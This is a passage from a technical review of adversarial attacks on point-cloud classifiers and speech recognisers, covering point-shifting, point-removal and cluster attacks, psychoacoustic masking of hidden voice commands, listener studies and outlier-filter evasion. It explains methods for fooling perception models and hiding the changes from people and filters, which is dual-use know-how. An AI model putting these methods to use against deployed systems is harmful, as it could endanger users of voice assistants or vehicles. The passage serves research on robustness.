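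If the attacker moves C so that its features become 2.5 and 2.4, u is still (4, 3) and the scores stay the same. Moving A so that its first feature drops to 3.5 changes u to (3.5, 3), and lamp then has the higher score, 3.8 to 3.5. Because a slight movement of C doesn't affect the loss, the gradient for C is zero and gradient descent leaves it where it is.

Adding a point can raise a maximum but never lower one, because A and B remain in the cloud. The attacker could make the lamp score highest by adding a point whose second feature is above 3.2, provided its first feature is at most 4. Removing a point can only lower a maximum, by an amount that depends on the next-highest value. Without A, the maximum of the first feature falls to 2, which is C's value. If C's value had been 3.9, the table would still have scored highest after A was removed.

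### Shifting every point a little

Xiang and colleagues chose PointNet as their target partly because earlier tests had shown that it tolerates missing and displaced points well. They minimised the margin loss, computed from the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities, plus the distance D(x, x') weighted by λ. When the attack only shifts points, each point in the altered cloud has a counterpart in the original, so D can be the ordinary L2 norm of the perturbation:

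D(x, x') = √( Σ |x'ᵢ − xᵢ|² )

The L2 norm of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared distances that the points move. For each attack, Xiang and colleagues tried ten values of λ in a binary search and kept the smallest perturbation that made PointNet output the target class.

The researchers sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each ModelNet40 object and scaled the object to fit in a ball of radius 1. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes, which include aeroplanes, bottles, chairs and toilets. For each object, they tried to make PointNet predict each of the other nine classes, giving 2,250 pairs of a victim object and a target class. They did not target the 30 smaller classes, so the experiment does not show that all of PointNet's classes are equally easy to produce.

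Shifting points succeeded for all 2,250 pairs. The mean L2 norm was 0.3032, and it ranged from 0.0874 for the easiest combination of classes to 0.4674 for the hardest. If all 1,024 points moved equally far, a norm of 0.3032 would mean a movement of 0.3032/√1024, or about 0.0095, for each point. On a car 4.5 metres long, where a radius of 1 corresponds to roughly 2.25 metres, this is about 2 centimetres. (Cars were not among the ten classes, so the example only illustrates the scale.)

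The calculation assumes that 0.3032 is the norm, not its square. The published formula includes the square root, and the distances that individual points moved also fit this reading. About 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, or about 1 centimetre on the car, and most of the others stayed within 0.03, or about 7 centimetres. If 0.3032 were the squared norm, the typical movement would be about 0.017, which is hard to reconcile with so many nearly stationary points. Max pooling would also be expected to produce uneven movement, because many points have little or no influence on the output.

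### Adding points and small objects

With added points, the two clouds no longer match point for point. Xiang and colleagues therefore measured how far each point y of the altered cloud S' lies from the nearest point x of the original cloud S. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these values, and the Chamfer distance is their average. In their version, both use squared distances:

Hausdorff:  D_H(S, S') = max over y in S' of ( min over x in S of |x − y|² )

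Chamfer:  D_C(S, S') = (1/|S'|) · Σ over y in S' of ( min over x in S of |x − y|² )

Here |S'| is the number of points in S'. The two measures can rank the same pair of attacks in opposite orders. Suppose one attack leaves 99 of 100 points on the original cloud and places one at a distance of 0.4 from it, while another places all 100 at a distance of 0.1. The first has a Hausdorff distance of 0.16 and a Chamfer distance of 0.0016, and the second scores 0.01 on both. Minimising the Chamfer distance therefore allows a few distant outliers, whereas minimising the Hausdorff distance favours many small shifts.

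Xiang and colleagues used a method they call initialize-and-shift to decide where new points should go. It starts by placing copies of existing points, preferably critical points, exactly on top of the originals. The copies do not change any of the maxima PointNet computes, so its output stays the same. The optimiser then shifts the copies and leaves the originals in place. The attacker can discard copies that barely move, because they add nothing to the shape.

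This attack also reached the target class for every pair. On average, it added 88 points when it minimised the Hausdorff distance and 51 when it minimised the Chamfer distance, counting only points more than 0.01 from the original cloud. The mean Hausdorff loss of 0.0105 is a squared distance, so the farthest new point was typically about 0.1 from the object, or about 23 centimetres on the car. In the distributions that Xiang and colleagues plotted, the farthest point was 0.18 away with the Hausdorff distance (about 40 centimetres on the car) and 0.42 away with the Chamfer distance (about 95 centimetres). Adding points is much less subtle than shifting them, and the distant points are obvious targets for a filter that removes outliers.

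Scattered points in mid-air are hard to produce physically, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to do it. They therefore also tested adding one to three compact clusters, which look like small balls near the object. The optimiser tends to get stuck close to where a cluster starts, so each cluster has to start in a promising place. To find such places, they took eight random objects from the target class and selected the 32 critical points of each that supplied the most features. They then used the DBSCAN clustering algorithm to group nearby points and discard outliers, resampled the largest groups to 32 points each, and used these as the starting clusters. To make PointNet classify a bottle as a chair, for instance, the attack starts by adding points in positions that PointNet relies on to recognise chairs.

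The optimiser then minimised the margin loss together with the width of each cluster and its Chamfer distance from the object. In a variant, Xiang and colleagues instead added miniature aeroplanes, each with 64 points and at three-tenths of its original size, to imitate small drones hovering around the object. The optimiser could alter these only slightly.

| Attack on PointNet | Success, all pairs | Success, hardest combination of classes |
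|---|---|---|
| Shifting points | 100% | 100% |
| Adding separate points | 100% | 100% |
| One cluster | 78.8% | 4.0% |
| Two clusters | 98.2% | 64.0% |
| Three clusters | 99.3% | 80.0% |
| One small object | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| Two small objects | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| Three small objects | 97.3% | 56.0% |

The abstract gives a success rate "higher than 99% for all targeted attacks", but five of the eight rows fall short of that. Success also varies widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Each combination of classes has 25 victim objects, so the 4.0% for a single cluster means the attack succeeded on one of them. A single cluster can raise only the features that respond to its part of space, which probably explains why a second one helps so much.

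A single cluster had an average width of 0.54, or about 1.2 metres on the car, while the average width with three clusters was 0.18, or about 40 centimetres. By the formula above, the mean Chamfer distance of 0.1744 for three clusters corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between the clusters and the object.

### Removing points

Xiang and colleagues did not let the attacker remove points, because they wanted the cloud to keep covering the object's surface. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied removal on its own in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*. A point is either present or absent, so removing it has no gradient, and testing every subset of 1,024 points is impossible. They therefore approximated removal by moving points to the centre of the cloud. After alignment, every cloud has its centre at the same position, so a point there should reveal almost nothing about the object's shape. They tested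 this on thousands of pairs of clouds, with 100 points removed from one cloud and the same points moved to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same answer in more than 95% of pairs.

Movement towards the centre does have a gradient. Zheng and colleagues gave each point a score:

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ²

L is the classification loss for the correct class and rᵢ is the point's distance from the centre. The score is positive if moving the point inwards would raise the loss, which means that the point contributes to the correct classification. The factor rᵢ² gives more weight to points far from the centre. The attack repeatedly removes the five points with the highest scores, recomputing the scores each time because removing one point can make its neighbours more important.

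One attack removed 200 of the 1,024 points from each ModelNet40 object and was tested on three networks, PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. PointNet++ applies PointNet repeatedly to small neighbourhoods of points, and DGCNN links each point to its neighbours and computes features from the links.

| Network | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after removal by score |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7% | 44.3% |
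| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% |

With 600 points gone, PointNet's accuracy was still above 80% if the choice was random, but nearly zero if it followed the scores.

Removing the points that supplied the most features to PointNet's pooled vector was less effective, leaving its accuracy at 58.1%. This may be because, as in the toy cloud, removing a critical point does little if another point has nearly the same value or if the final layers make little use of that feature. The score accounts for the final layers because it is based on the loss.

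These attacks are untargeted, and some arguably change the object itself. High-scoring points tend to cluster in parts that people also find important, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues note that people, too, mistook what remained of some clouds for other objects. In those cases the network's answer is hardly an error, so the accuracy figures probably overstate how often the attack fools a network without changing what a person would see.

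### Moving as few points as possible

A small perturbation can consist of tiny movements of all points or larger movements of a few. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, looked for the second kind. Their attack gives each point pᵢ a movement eᵢ and a switch aᵢ, which is 1 if the point moves and 0 if it does not:

p'ᵢ = pᵢ + aᵢeᵢ

minimise over a and e:  λ₁ · Σ aᵢ + λ₂ · D(P, P') + h(P')

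P and P' are the original and altered clouds. The first term counts the points that move, the second limits the distortion, and h is the margin by which the correct class leads, or zero if it doesn't lead. Finding the smallest set of points to move is computationally intractable in general, so Kim and colleagues let each switch take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. The penalty on the sum drives many switches to exactly 0. After the search, they set the rest to 1.

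For D, they used unsquared versions of the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. These versions measure both from each altered point to the nearest original point and from each original point to the nearest altered one, then take the larger result. Measuring in one direction alone can miss the gap that a displaced point leaves behind. Because of these differences, their distances are not comparable with those of Xiang and colleagues.

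Against PointNet on ModelNet40, the attack caused an error for 89.4% of objects and moved an average of 36 of the 1,024 points, or about 3.5%. In the same comparison, an untargeted version of the method by Xiang and colleagues moved 967 points. That count includes even the smallest movements, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that 80% of points barely move. The untargeted version had a success rate of only 85.9%, even though targeted attacks, which are harder, had always succeeded in the original experiment. Kim and colleagues stopped the untargeted version after 250 steps, so the lower rate may be due more to their set-up than to the method.

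About half of the points that Kim and colleagues' attack moved were critical points, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of one. But knowing the critical points is not enough, because the attacker also has to compute where the points should go. Kim and colleagues also tested an older rule that picks points from the critical set, which they adapted to shift those points. It succeeded for only 19% of objects and moved 50 points on average.

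Kim and colleagues repeated the test on other networks and on ScanObjectNN, a collection of about 15,000 objects from scans of real rooms. These objects have missing parts, measurement noise and pieces of the background attached, unlike the clean computer models in ModelNet40.

| Network | ModelNet40: success, points moved | ScanObjectNN: success, points moved |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.4%, 36 | 91.7%, 34 |
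| PointNet++ | 88.8%, 59 | 94.1%, 50 |
| SpiderCNN | 89.9%, 57 | 86.3%, 57 |
| PointASNL | 72.2%, 45 | 55.9%, 47 |
| DGCNN | 62.2%, 107 | 66.5%, 103 |

DGCNN resisted the attacks best on ModelNet40 and was also the network least affected by removed points. Zheng and colleagues suspect that its features, which combine information from neighbouring points, compensate for the loss of a few. The networks were about as vulnerable on real scans as on CAD models, except for PointASNL, which was more robust on the scans.

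In *Less Is More*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) report a 100% success rate for attacks of this kind, higher than in earlier work. They select a small set of points by their joint effect, because points that have little effect individually can have a much larger effect when moved together.

### Newer networks and scanned objects

Since PointNet appeared in 2016, researchers have built point-cloud classifiers on other principles. In *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the 2018 method of shifting points on PointNet, DGCNN and the newer PCT and PointMamba. PCT is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and PointMamba is a state-space model, which reads the points as a sequence and updates a running summary. With full access to the network, the method caused an error in 100%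 of attempts on all four, on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, so the newer networks were no harder to attack than PointNet. It also distorted the objects less than the six other attacks whose distortion the researchers measured on PointNet, and it took an average of 12.8 seconds per object. Examples made on one network usually failed on the others.

DGCNN is harder to fool when the attacker may move only a few points, as in Kim and colleagues' attack, but attacks succeed 100% of the time when they can move every point.

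Some recent methods change the shape in other ways. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, bend the whole object smoothly instead of keeping every point close to its original position. Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026), in *TOPO-ADV*, try to change an object's topology, meaning features such as separate parts, loops and enclosed cavities. Their attack connects points at growing distances, computes the scales at which these features appear and disappear, and includes the result in the loss. On ModelNet40, it succeeded for 99.86% of objects against PointNet and for all of them against DGCNN. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, it succeeded every time against both.

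The ablation by Nampoothiry and colleagues gives little support for their conclusion that topology is a previously overlooked weakness of these networks. The attack on PointNet still succeeded for 99.19% of objects when they removed the topological and surface-preserving terms and kept only the classification loss. They let each point move by up to 0.55, more than half the radius of an object in a ball of radius 1. Most points may have moved much less, but a success rate near 100% is unsurprising with such a loose limit. Raising the limit to 1.0 increased the success rate by only 0.09 percentage points.

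Even with full access, not every method succeeds on every object. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) reports tests on ScanObjectNN of PF-Attack, which was designed mainly to transfer between networks. The attack fooled PointNet for 88.3% of objects and three newer networks for 92.9% to 98.5%.

Nearly all of these recent results are for untargeted attacks. *APC* (2026), which proposes a defence, gives the usual reason, which is that untargeted white-box attacks are generally the strongest and so test a defence hardest. They are less informative about an attacker who wants one particular answer. The evidence that an attacker can choose which wrong label the classifier gives still comes largely from the 2018 experiments with PointNet and ten classes of clean computer models. An attacker can compute gradients for any target class on the newer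 networks, just as on PointNet, so targeted attacks on them are probably feasible. However, a 100% error rate under untargeted attack does not show how much more distortion a targeted attack would need.

Tests on ScanObjectNN are closer to real measurements, but its objects are indoor furnishings, and the attacker changes their coordinates after the scan. Every attack described here also starts with an isolated object of about 1,024 points and can place any point as precisely as the file allows.

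## Whether people can hear or see the change

Laboratory attacks limit the size of the perturbation using a measure such as its peak level in decibels or the sum of the squared distances that points move. These measures do not reliably match what people hear or see. A faint hiss that is inaudible under a loud vowel can be obvious at the same amplitude in the pause that follows. A point moved 3 centimetres along the surface of a car's bonnet still looks like part of the bonnet, but one moved 3 centimetres above it can look like a spike.

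A speech attack can go unnoticed in three senses. The listener may hear noise but not make out the hidden command. The noise may be so faint that the recording seems ordinary unless the listener compares it with the original. Hardest to achieve is a recording that nobody can tell from the original even side by side. Researchers have tested speech attacks against all three standards, but for several point-cloud attacks described as imperceptible, the only evidence is measurements of geometric distance.

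### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression relies on masking to save space. For each short stretch of sound, the encoder estimates how much noise the recording would hide in each frequency band, then stores that band just precisely enough to keep the added noise inaudible.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same estimates to decide where to put a perturbation. The thresholds, taken from the MP3 model, specify how much energy the attacker can add in each time window and frequency band. A 60 dB tone at 1 kHz, for example, raises the threshold around 1 kHz, so a perturbation there can go unheard even if it would be audible in silence.

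The researchers attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of how speech sounds follow one another. Their partial reverse-engineering of an Amazon Echo's software indicated that it also used Kaldi. Before optimising the sound, they aligned the target phrase with the recording so that each part of the phrase fell where it needed the least change. The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases and took less than two minutes for a ten-second recording on an ordinary desktop processor. The 98% is the best result across several limits on how far the perturbation could exceed the hearing thresholds, so it may not apply to the quietest examples.

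Schönherr and colleagues then ran a two-part listening test. In the first part, people wrote down what they heard. They understood the original words as well as before, and nobody could make out the target phrase. In the second part, people rated the sound quality of different versions, and the versions that used the hearing thresholds to mask the noise scored much better. These results do not show that the noise was inaudible, and Schönherr and colleagues describe the altered recordings only as barely distinguishable from the originals.

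Masking may also make the attack easier to disrupt. An MP3 encoder discards inaudible detail below the masking thresholds, which is where the perturbation is. Compression could therefore damage the perturbation while leaving the speech almost unchanged.

### How the masking threshold enters the loss

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, added the masking threshold to the attacker's loss. They attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser that was among the best at the time.

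Speech changes quickly, so the threshold has to follow it from moment to moment. The method cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and starts a new window every 512 samples. At 16,000 samples a second, each window lasts 128 milliseconds and a new one begins every 32 milliseconds. A Fourier transform splits each window into 1,025 frequency bins, and the level of bin k in decibels is

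p(k) = 10 · log₁₀ |s(k)/N|²

Here s(k) is the output of the transform for that bin and N is the window length. The method then shifts the recording's levels so that its loudest bin is at 96 dB, and shifts the perturbation's levels by the same amount to keep the two comparable.

The next step is to find the maskers, the components loud enough to hide others. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum and louder than the threshold in quiet, which is the faintest level people can hear at that frequency with no other sound. It must also be the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides frequencies according to the ear's ability to separate them, so half a Bark covers a narrow range at low frequencies and a wide one at high frequencies. Each masker raises the threshold around it, by an amount that falls off at different rates towards lower and higher frequencies. Adding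 up the contributions of all the maskers and the threshold in quiet gives the masking threshold θ(k).

The penalty compares the perturbation's level in each bin, p_δ(k), with this threshold:

ℓ_θ = average over all bins of max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

Suppose the threshold is 40 dB in each of two bins, and the perturbation reaches 46 dB in one and 30 dB in the other. The first bin's penalty is 46 − 40 = 6. The second's is 0, because 30 − 40 is negative and the formula replaces negative values with 0. The average penalty is 3. The 10 dB to spare in the second bin does not offset the excess in the first, which a listener could still hear. But the optimiser can raise the second bin to 40 dB, about three times its amplitude, without increasing the penalty. A limit on the peak amplitude, like the one Carlini and Wagner used in 2018, treats all frequencies alike, so it cannot distinguish between the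 two bins.

The full loss is the recogniser's loss for the target phrase plus α · ℓ_θ, where α sets the weight of the penalty. Qin and colleagues found this loss hard to minimise from the start. A large perturbation exceeds the threshold in many places, and the optimiser has to reduce it in all of them while also making the recogniser output the phrase. They therefore split the search into two stages.

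The first stage ignores masking by setting α to 0. It limits the peak amplitude of the perturbation and gradually tightens the limit, much as the 2018 attack did. The second stage starts from that small perturbation, removes the amplitude limit and turns on the penalty, with α at a low value such as 0.05. Every 20 steps, the program raises α if the recogniser still outputs the target phrase, which pushes the perturbation further below the threshold. Every 50 steps, it lowers α if the recogniser no longer outputs the phrase. The perturbation can end up with a higher peak than before and still be harder to hear, because the extra energy goes where the speech masks it.

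The attack made Lingvo output the exact target for all 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings that Qin and colleagues tried. Each target was a full sentence about as long as the original. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

### What listeners noticed

For the listening study, Qin and colleagues picked 100 of these examples at random. They also attacked Lingvo with the 2018 method, using the same recordings and target phrases, so that listeners could compare the two attacks. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and removed three who got obvious questions wrong. Each person took one of three 20-question tests and could replay the recordings as often as they liked. The instructions told them to wear headphones but did not explain the purpose of the study.

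In one test, people heard a single recording and said whether it contained background noise. In another, they heard two versions and chose the more natural-sounding one. In the last, they said whether two recordings were identical.

| Answer | No alteration | Masked perturbation | 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Chose the clean version of a pair | 50% by chance | 66% | 82% |
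| Called the pair identical | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Masking made a large difference to how natural the attack sounded. When people compared the two attacks, they chose the masked version as more natural 83% of the time, about as often as they chose clean audio over the 2018 attack.

Whether the masked perturbation is inaudible depends on the test. On a single recording, the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. When people could compare it with the original, they chose correctly 66% of the time, well above chance. If they heard the difference in a share d of the trials and guessed in the rest, then d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.66, so d = 0.32, or about a third of the trials. The same correction for guessing gives about 11% for the test with identical pairs and 5% for single recordings. The figure is probably higher for the choice between two versions because people have to answer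 even when they are unsure, so faint impressions count. In the other tests, an unsure listener can say that nothing is wrong.

For most attacks on a file, the single-recording test is the most realistic, because the listener usually has no clean version for comparison, as when a stranger sends a voice message. The other two tests matter more if the attacker alters something the victim knows well, such as a popular song, but the study used only read speech.

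The data rule out an effect as strong as that of the 2018 attack, but a non-significant result does not rule out a modest one. If Qin and colleagues divided the 77 remaining people evenly, about 26 took each test and gave about 510 answers in total, or about 170 for each of the three kinds of recording. The margin of error for the difference between 23% and 19% would then be roughly nine percentage points either way, and probably wider because each person gave several answers.

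Because the study was online, the researchers also could not check what headphones people wore, how loud the sound was or how noisy the room was, and poor equipment makes any faint noise harder to hear. Volume matters especially for this attack because the threshold in quiet is a physical sound level, while a file's loudness depends on how it is played. A listener who turns the volume up may hear parts of the perturbation that were calculated to be too faint. The study collected no personal data, so it can't show whether younger people, who usually hear high frequencies better, noticed more.

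On the other hand, participants listened more carefully than most people would. They knew to listen for noise or differences, could replay the sound, and improved by about 3% from the first half of the test to the second. Comparisons within the study are more reliable than the absolute rates, because the same kind of people heard every version on the same kind of equipment. The absolute rates depend on context. When Qin and colleagues repeated the test with louder examples, made to survive echoes in a room, people heard noise in only 6% of the clean recordings instead of 19%. The researchers think the obviously noisy examples made the clean ones easier to recognise.

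### Why small movements can leave visible outliers

Limiting the total change to an image hides it fairly well, because faint noise gets lost among a photograph's colours, textures and shading. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, argue that this does not carry over to point clouds, which have no texture or shading. A viewer has to infer the shape mainly from its outline and the depth of the points, so a single point outside the outline can look like a spike.

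Xiang and colleagues used the L2 norm to limit how far points moved, but the norm does not prevent visible outliers. Their average of about 0.30 could come from moving all the points slightly, or from moving one point by 0.30 and leaving the rest in place, which would make that point stand out. Attacks on PointNet tend to move points unevenly because of its critical points.

The norm also doesn't depend on the direction in which a point moves. If 1,024 points are spread evenly over a surface of 4 square units, neighbours are about 0.06 units apart. Sliding a point 0.03 units along the surface keeps it within the normal gap between points, but moving it the same distance straight outwards leaves a bump and adds the same amount to the norm. Later attacks are therefore designed to keep the points on the surface, or at least to keep the surface smooth.

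### Keeping the surface smooth

Wen and colleagues added a penalty for changes in curvature to the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances. Their attack, GeoA3, estimates the curvature at a point p from its 16 nearest neighbours q:

κ(p) = average over q of |⟨(q − p)/|q − p|, n⟩|

The vector n is the normal, which has length 1 and points straight out of the surface, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. On a flat table top, the lines from p to its neighbours are at right angles to the normal, so κ is 0. If the neighbours are 0.06 away and the attacker lifts p by 0.03, each inner product becomes 0.03/√(0.03² + 0.06²), or about 0.45. If the attacker slides p sideways instead, κ stays at 0. The penalty is the squared difference between the curvature at each altered point and at the nearest original point, averaged over the cloud. A point on the sharp edge of the table can therefore keep its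 high curvature, but a new spike in the middle of the top raises the penalty sharply.

GeoA3 succeeded every time in targeted attacks on PointNet, using the same ten classes as Xiang and colleagues. Wen and colleagues measured each cloud's roughness as the largest average distance of any group of neighbouring points from a flat plane through them. Roughness was 0.097 for GeoA3 and 0.177 for the 2018 attack. GeoA3's roughness rose to 0.159 without the Hausdorff distance in its loss and to 0.106 without the curvature penalty, so most of the improvement came from the Hausdorff distance, the older measure.

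Wen and colleagues also showed 128 Mechanical Turk participants pictures of an original cloud and two adversarial versions, one from GeoA3 and one from the earlier attack, and asked which version looked more like the original. Participants chose the GeoA3 version in 82% of 1,500 trials. This shows that GeoA3 distorts the shape less visibly than the earlier attack, but not whether people would notice the distortion. In the speech study, people preferred the masked perturbation to the 2018 attack at almost the same rate, 83%, but could often tell the perturbed audio from clean audio. Wen and colleagues did not report the corresponding comparison with an unaltered cloud. Their participants also saw still pictures, and someone who can rotate a cloud may notice points that a single view hides.

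### Moving points along the surface

*Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proposed SI-Adv, an attack that restricts the direction in which each point can move. For each point, the attack estimates the normal from the nearest neighbours. It then rotates the coordinates so that two axes lie in the tangent plane, which touches the surface at that point, and the third follows the normal. The attacker computes the gradient in these coordinates and sets its third component to zero.

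If the gradient at a point is (0.3, 0.4, 1.2), its length is 1.3, but only (0.3, 0.4, 0), with a length of 0.5, remains when the point has to stay on the surface. In this example, the attacker gives up more than half of the possible effect. The attacker can also use the remaining length to choose which points to move. When Huang and colleagues moved only the 30% of points with the highest values, the accuracy of different classifiers fell by more than 40%.

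A curved surface bends away from its tangent plane, so a long step along the plane still leaves the surface. On a rounded chair leg with a radius of 0.1, a step of 0.05 along the plane ends about 0.012 above the wood. SI-Adv reduces this error by taking many small steps and computing new planes after each one.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, let points leave the surface but pull them back toward it. They trained a neural network to remove noise from point clouds, through which it learned the direction to the surface from any position in space. At each step, the attack adds this direction to the one that would fool the classifier, with a weight that grows with the distance the point has already moved. When they reversed the pull to push points away from the surface, all six of their distortion measures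 got worse.

The comparison with earlier methods shows how much the choice of measure matters. Each attack compared is untargeted and fooled PointNet on every ModelNet40 object.

| Attack | L2 norm | Hausdorff distance (× 10⁻²) | Chamfer distance (× 10⁻⁴) | Curvature measure (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.863 | 4.372 | 6.115 | 1.215 |
| GeoA3 | 1.307 | 0.497 | 4.646 | 0.396 |
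| SI-Adv | 0.731 | 2.595 | 2.768 | 0.271 |
| Point-to-surface field | 0.366 | 0.358 | 1.110 | 0.260 |

GeoA3 distorts the objects more than the 2018 attack does by the L2 norm, but its results are almost nine times closer to the originals by the Hausdorff distance. The participants in Wen and colleagues' study clearly preferred GeoA3, so the Hausdorff distance matches human judgement here and the L2 norm does not. The Hausdorff distance has a weakness too, because it measures how far a moved point is from the nearest original point, not from the surface. A point that slides into a gap between original points therefore counts as displaced, which may partly explain SI-Adv's high value.

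The point-to-surface attack has the lowest value in every column, which is good evidence that it distorts the objects less than the other three. Tang and colleagues call it imperceptible based on these measures and pictures in the paper, but they did not test it on viewers.

### Hiding changes in complicated parts

Qin and colleagues' attack makes its perturbation loudest where the speech can cover it. *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to shapes with an attack called HiT-ADV. It deforms the parts of an object where the curvature varies strongly, because people are less likely to notice changes there. They quickly notice a dent in a table top, which they know should be flat, but they don't know exactly how the leaves of a potted plant should look.

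To choose these parts, Lou and colleagues add two scores for each point. The first is Zheng and colleagues' saliency score, which estimates how much the point contributes to the correct classification. The second is the standard deviation of the curvature among the point's neighbours. The attack selects a few centres with high totals and optimises a movement for each. Every other point moves by a weighted average of the centres' movements, with nearby centres weighted most. If one centre moves by 0.04 and another stays still, a point for which the first has three times the weight of the second moves by 0.03. Neighbouring points have similar weights, so they move together and the surface bends without leaving single points out of place.

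HiT-ADV fooled PointNet and DGCNN on every ModelNet40 object. Its altered clouds also stayed closest to the originals in curvature variation, differing by 0.47 on PointNet, compared with 0.95 for the 2018 attack, 1.46 for SI-Adv and 1.71 for GeoA3. HiT-ADV uses a closely related quantity to choose where to deform the object, so this comparison favours it. On a measure based on the distances between neighbouring points, HiT-ADV did slightly worse on PointNet than the 2018 attack.

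It is plausible that people overlook changes in complicated regions, but Lou and colleagues present this as an intuition, which they support with measurements and pictures. Masking in hearing rests on decades of experiments that measured how loud a tone must be before people hear it. HiT-ADV has no comparable threshold for when people notice that a leaf has moved.

The claim that people cannot see the change is weakest for Topo-ADV, the 2026 attack by Nampoothiry and colleagues that changes features such as loops and cavities. They describe the altered clouds as geometrically indistinguishable from the originals, but report an average Hausdorff distance of 0.23 on ModelNet40. For an object scaled to a radius of 1, the farthest point is typically at least 0.23 from the nearest original point, or about half a metre on a car 4.5 metres long. Like SI-Adv, the attack removes the part of each movement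 that points away from the original surface, so points move along a tangent plane, but over such a distance that plane can be far from a curved surface.

Nampoothiry and colleagues' strongest evidence is a measure of how evenly the points are spaced, where lower is better. Topo-ADV scores 0.012 on PointNet, and the ten attacks they compare it with score between 0.29 and 0.38. Those ten scores are identical to the ones Lou and colleagues published two years earlier, so Nampoothiry and colleagues seem to have copied them and calculated only their own. A different implementation of the measure could account for much of the gap. On the curvature measure, Topo-ADV scores 1.23 against PointNet, which is worse than HiT-ADV and the 2018 attack. Against DGCNN it scores 2.85, compared with 0.19 for HiT-ADV. They did not test the clouds on viewers either.

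### Does it matter if nobody is watching?

Nobody looks at the point cloud in a moving car. The software processes each cloud within a fraction of a second and then replaces it with the next, so an attacker who can alter the cloud doesn't need to hide the change from a viewer. A passer-by could at most notice the equipment or object that causes the alteration. Whether people can notice the change matters more for speech, because they are often, though not always, in the room with the device.

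The usual reply is that software can look for outliers too. A common filter, statistical outlier removal, deletes points whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually large. A point floating above the bonnet is as easy for this filter to detect as it is for a person to see, so an attack that stays close to the surface should survive better. Wen and colleagues tested this by filtering their targeted examples before giving them to PointNet.

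| Points removed by the filter | Success of the 2018 attack | Success of GeoA3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 83.5% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 11.7% |

Deleting about ten of the 1,024 points defeated the 2018 attack almost completely, while GeoA3 still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Part of this advantage comes from GeoA3's loss function, which keeps raising the target's score after the classifier has chosen it. When 10% of the points were removed, GeoA3 succeeded 31.6% of the time with this loss and 21.2% with the ordinary margin loss. But giving the 2018 attack the stronger loss hardly helped it, which suggests that the geometric constraints matter more.

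Lou and colleagues got a different ranking with untargeted attacks. After outlier removal, the 2018 attack still fooled PointNet on 24% of objects and GeoA3 on only 19%, compared with 50% for SI-Adv and 88% for HiT-ADV. Untargeted attacks are easier, which helps explain why the 2018 method did so much better than in Wen and colleagues' test. The low figure for GeoA3 may be due to different settings or a stricter filter. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, GeoA3's success rate also fell to 19% when the filter removed 15% of the points.

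In the same comparison, a conspicuous attack also passed the filter. AOF, a 2022 attack that alters the frequency components of a shape, still succeeded for 86% of objects on PointNet after outlier removal, nearly as often as HiT-ADV, even though it changed the curvature variation more than any other attack in the comparison. The filter removes isolated points, so a distortion that moves many neighbouring points together can pass it even if a person would see it at once. Staying close to the surface helps an attack pass this filter, but it isn't necessary, and the results for GeoA3 show that it isn't always sufficient.

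Hiding a perturbation on the surface also conflicts with making it work on a real object. If every point slides along the surface, the shape stays the same and only the choice of sampled points changes, so a new scan would sample other points and remove the attack. Wen and colleagues therefore built a second version of GeoA3 that does the opposite of SI-Adv, keeping only the part of each movement that is perpendicular to the surface so that the shape itself changes. This version also penalises uneven spacing. They reconstructed a continuous surface from each altered cloud and sampled new points from it. The targeted attack still succeeded in 19.7% of cases on PointNet, 11.2% on PointNet++ and 8.2% on DGCNN.

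## Attacks without access to the model

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can either query the model or use a substitute model. In a query attack, the attacker submits altered inputs and uses the outputs to choose the next alteration. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on the substitute and relies on them to fool the target too.

An attacker can use queries without knowing how the victim model works, but must be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, often thousands of times, without being noticed. Transfer attacks, which develop the adversarial examples on a substitute model, require no contact with the victim, but they work only if the two models make similar mistakes. An attacker can also combine the methods, for instance by using the victim's outputs to build a better substitute.

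Queries also differ in how much each answer reveals, from a score for every character in every frame down to the bare transcript.

### Searching with the model's scores

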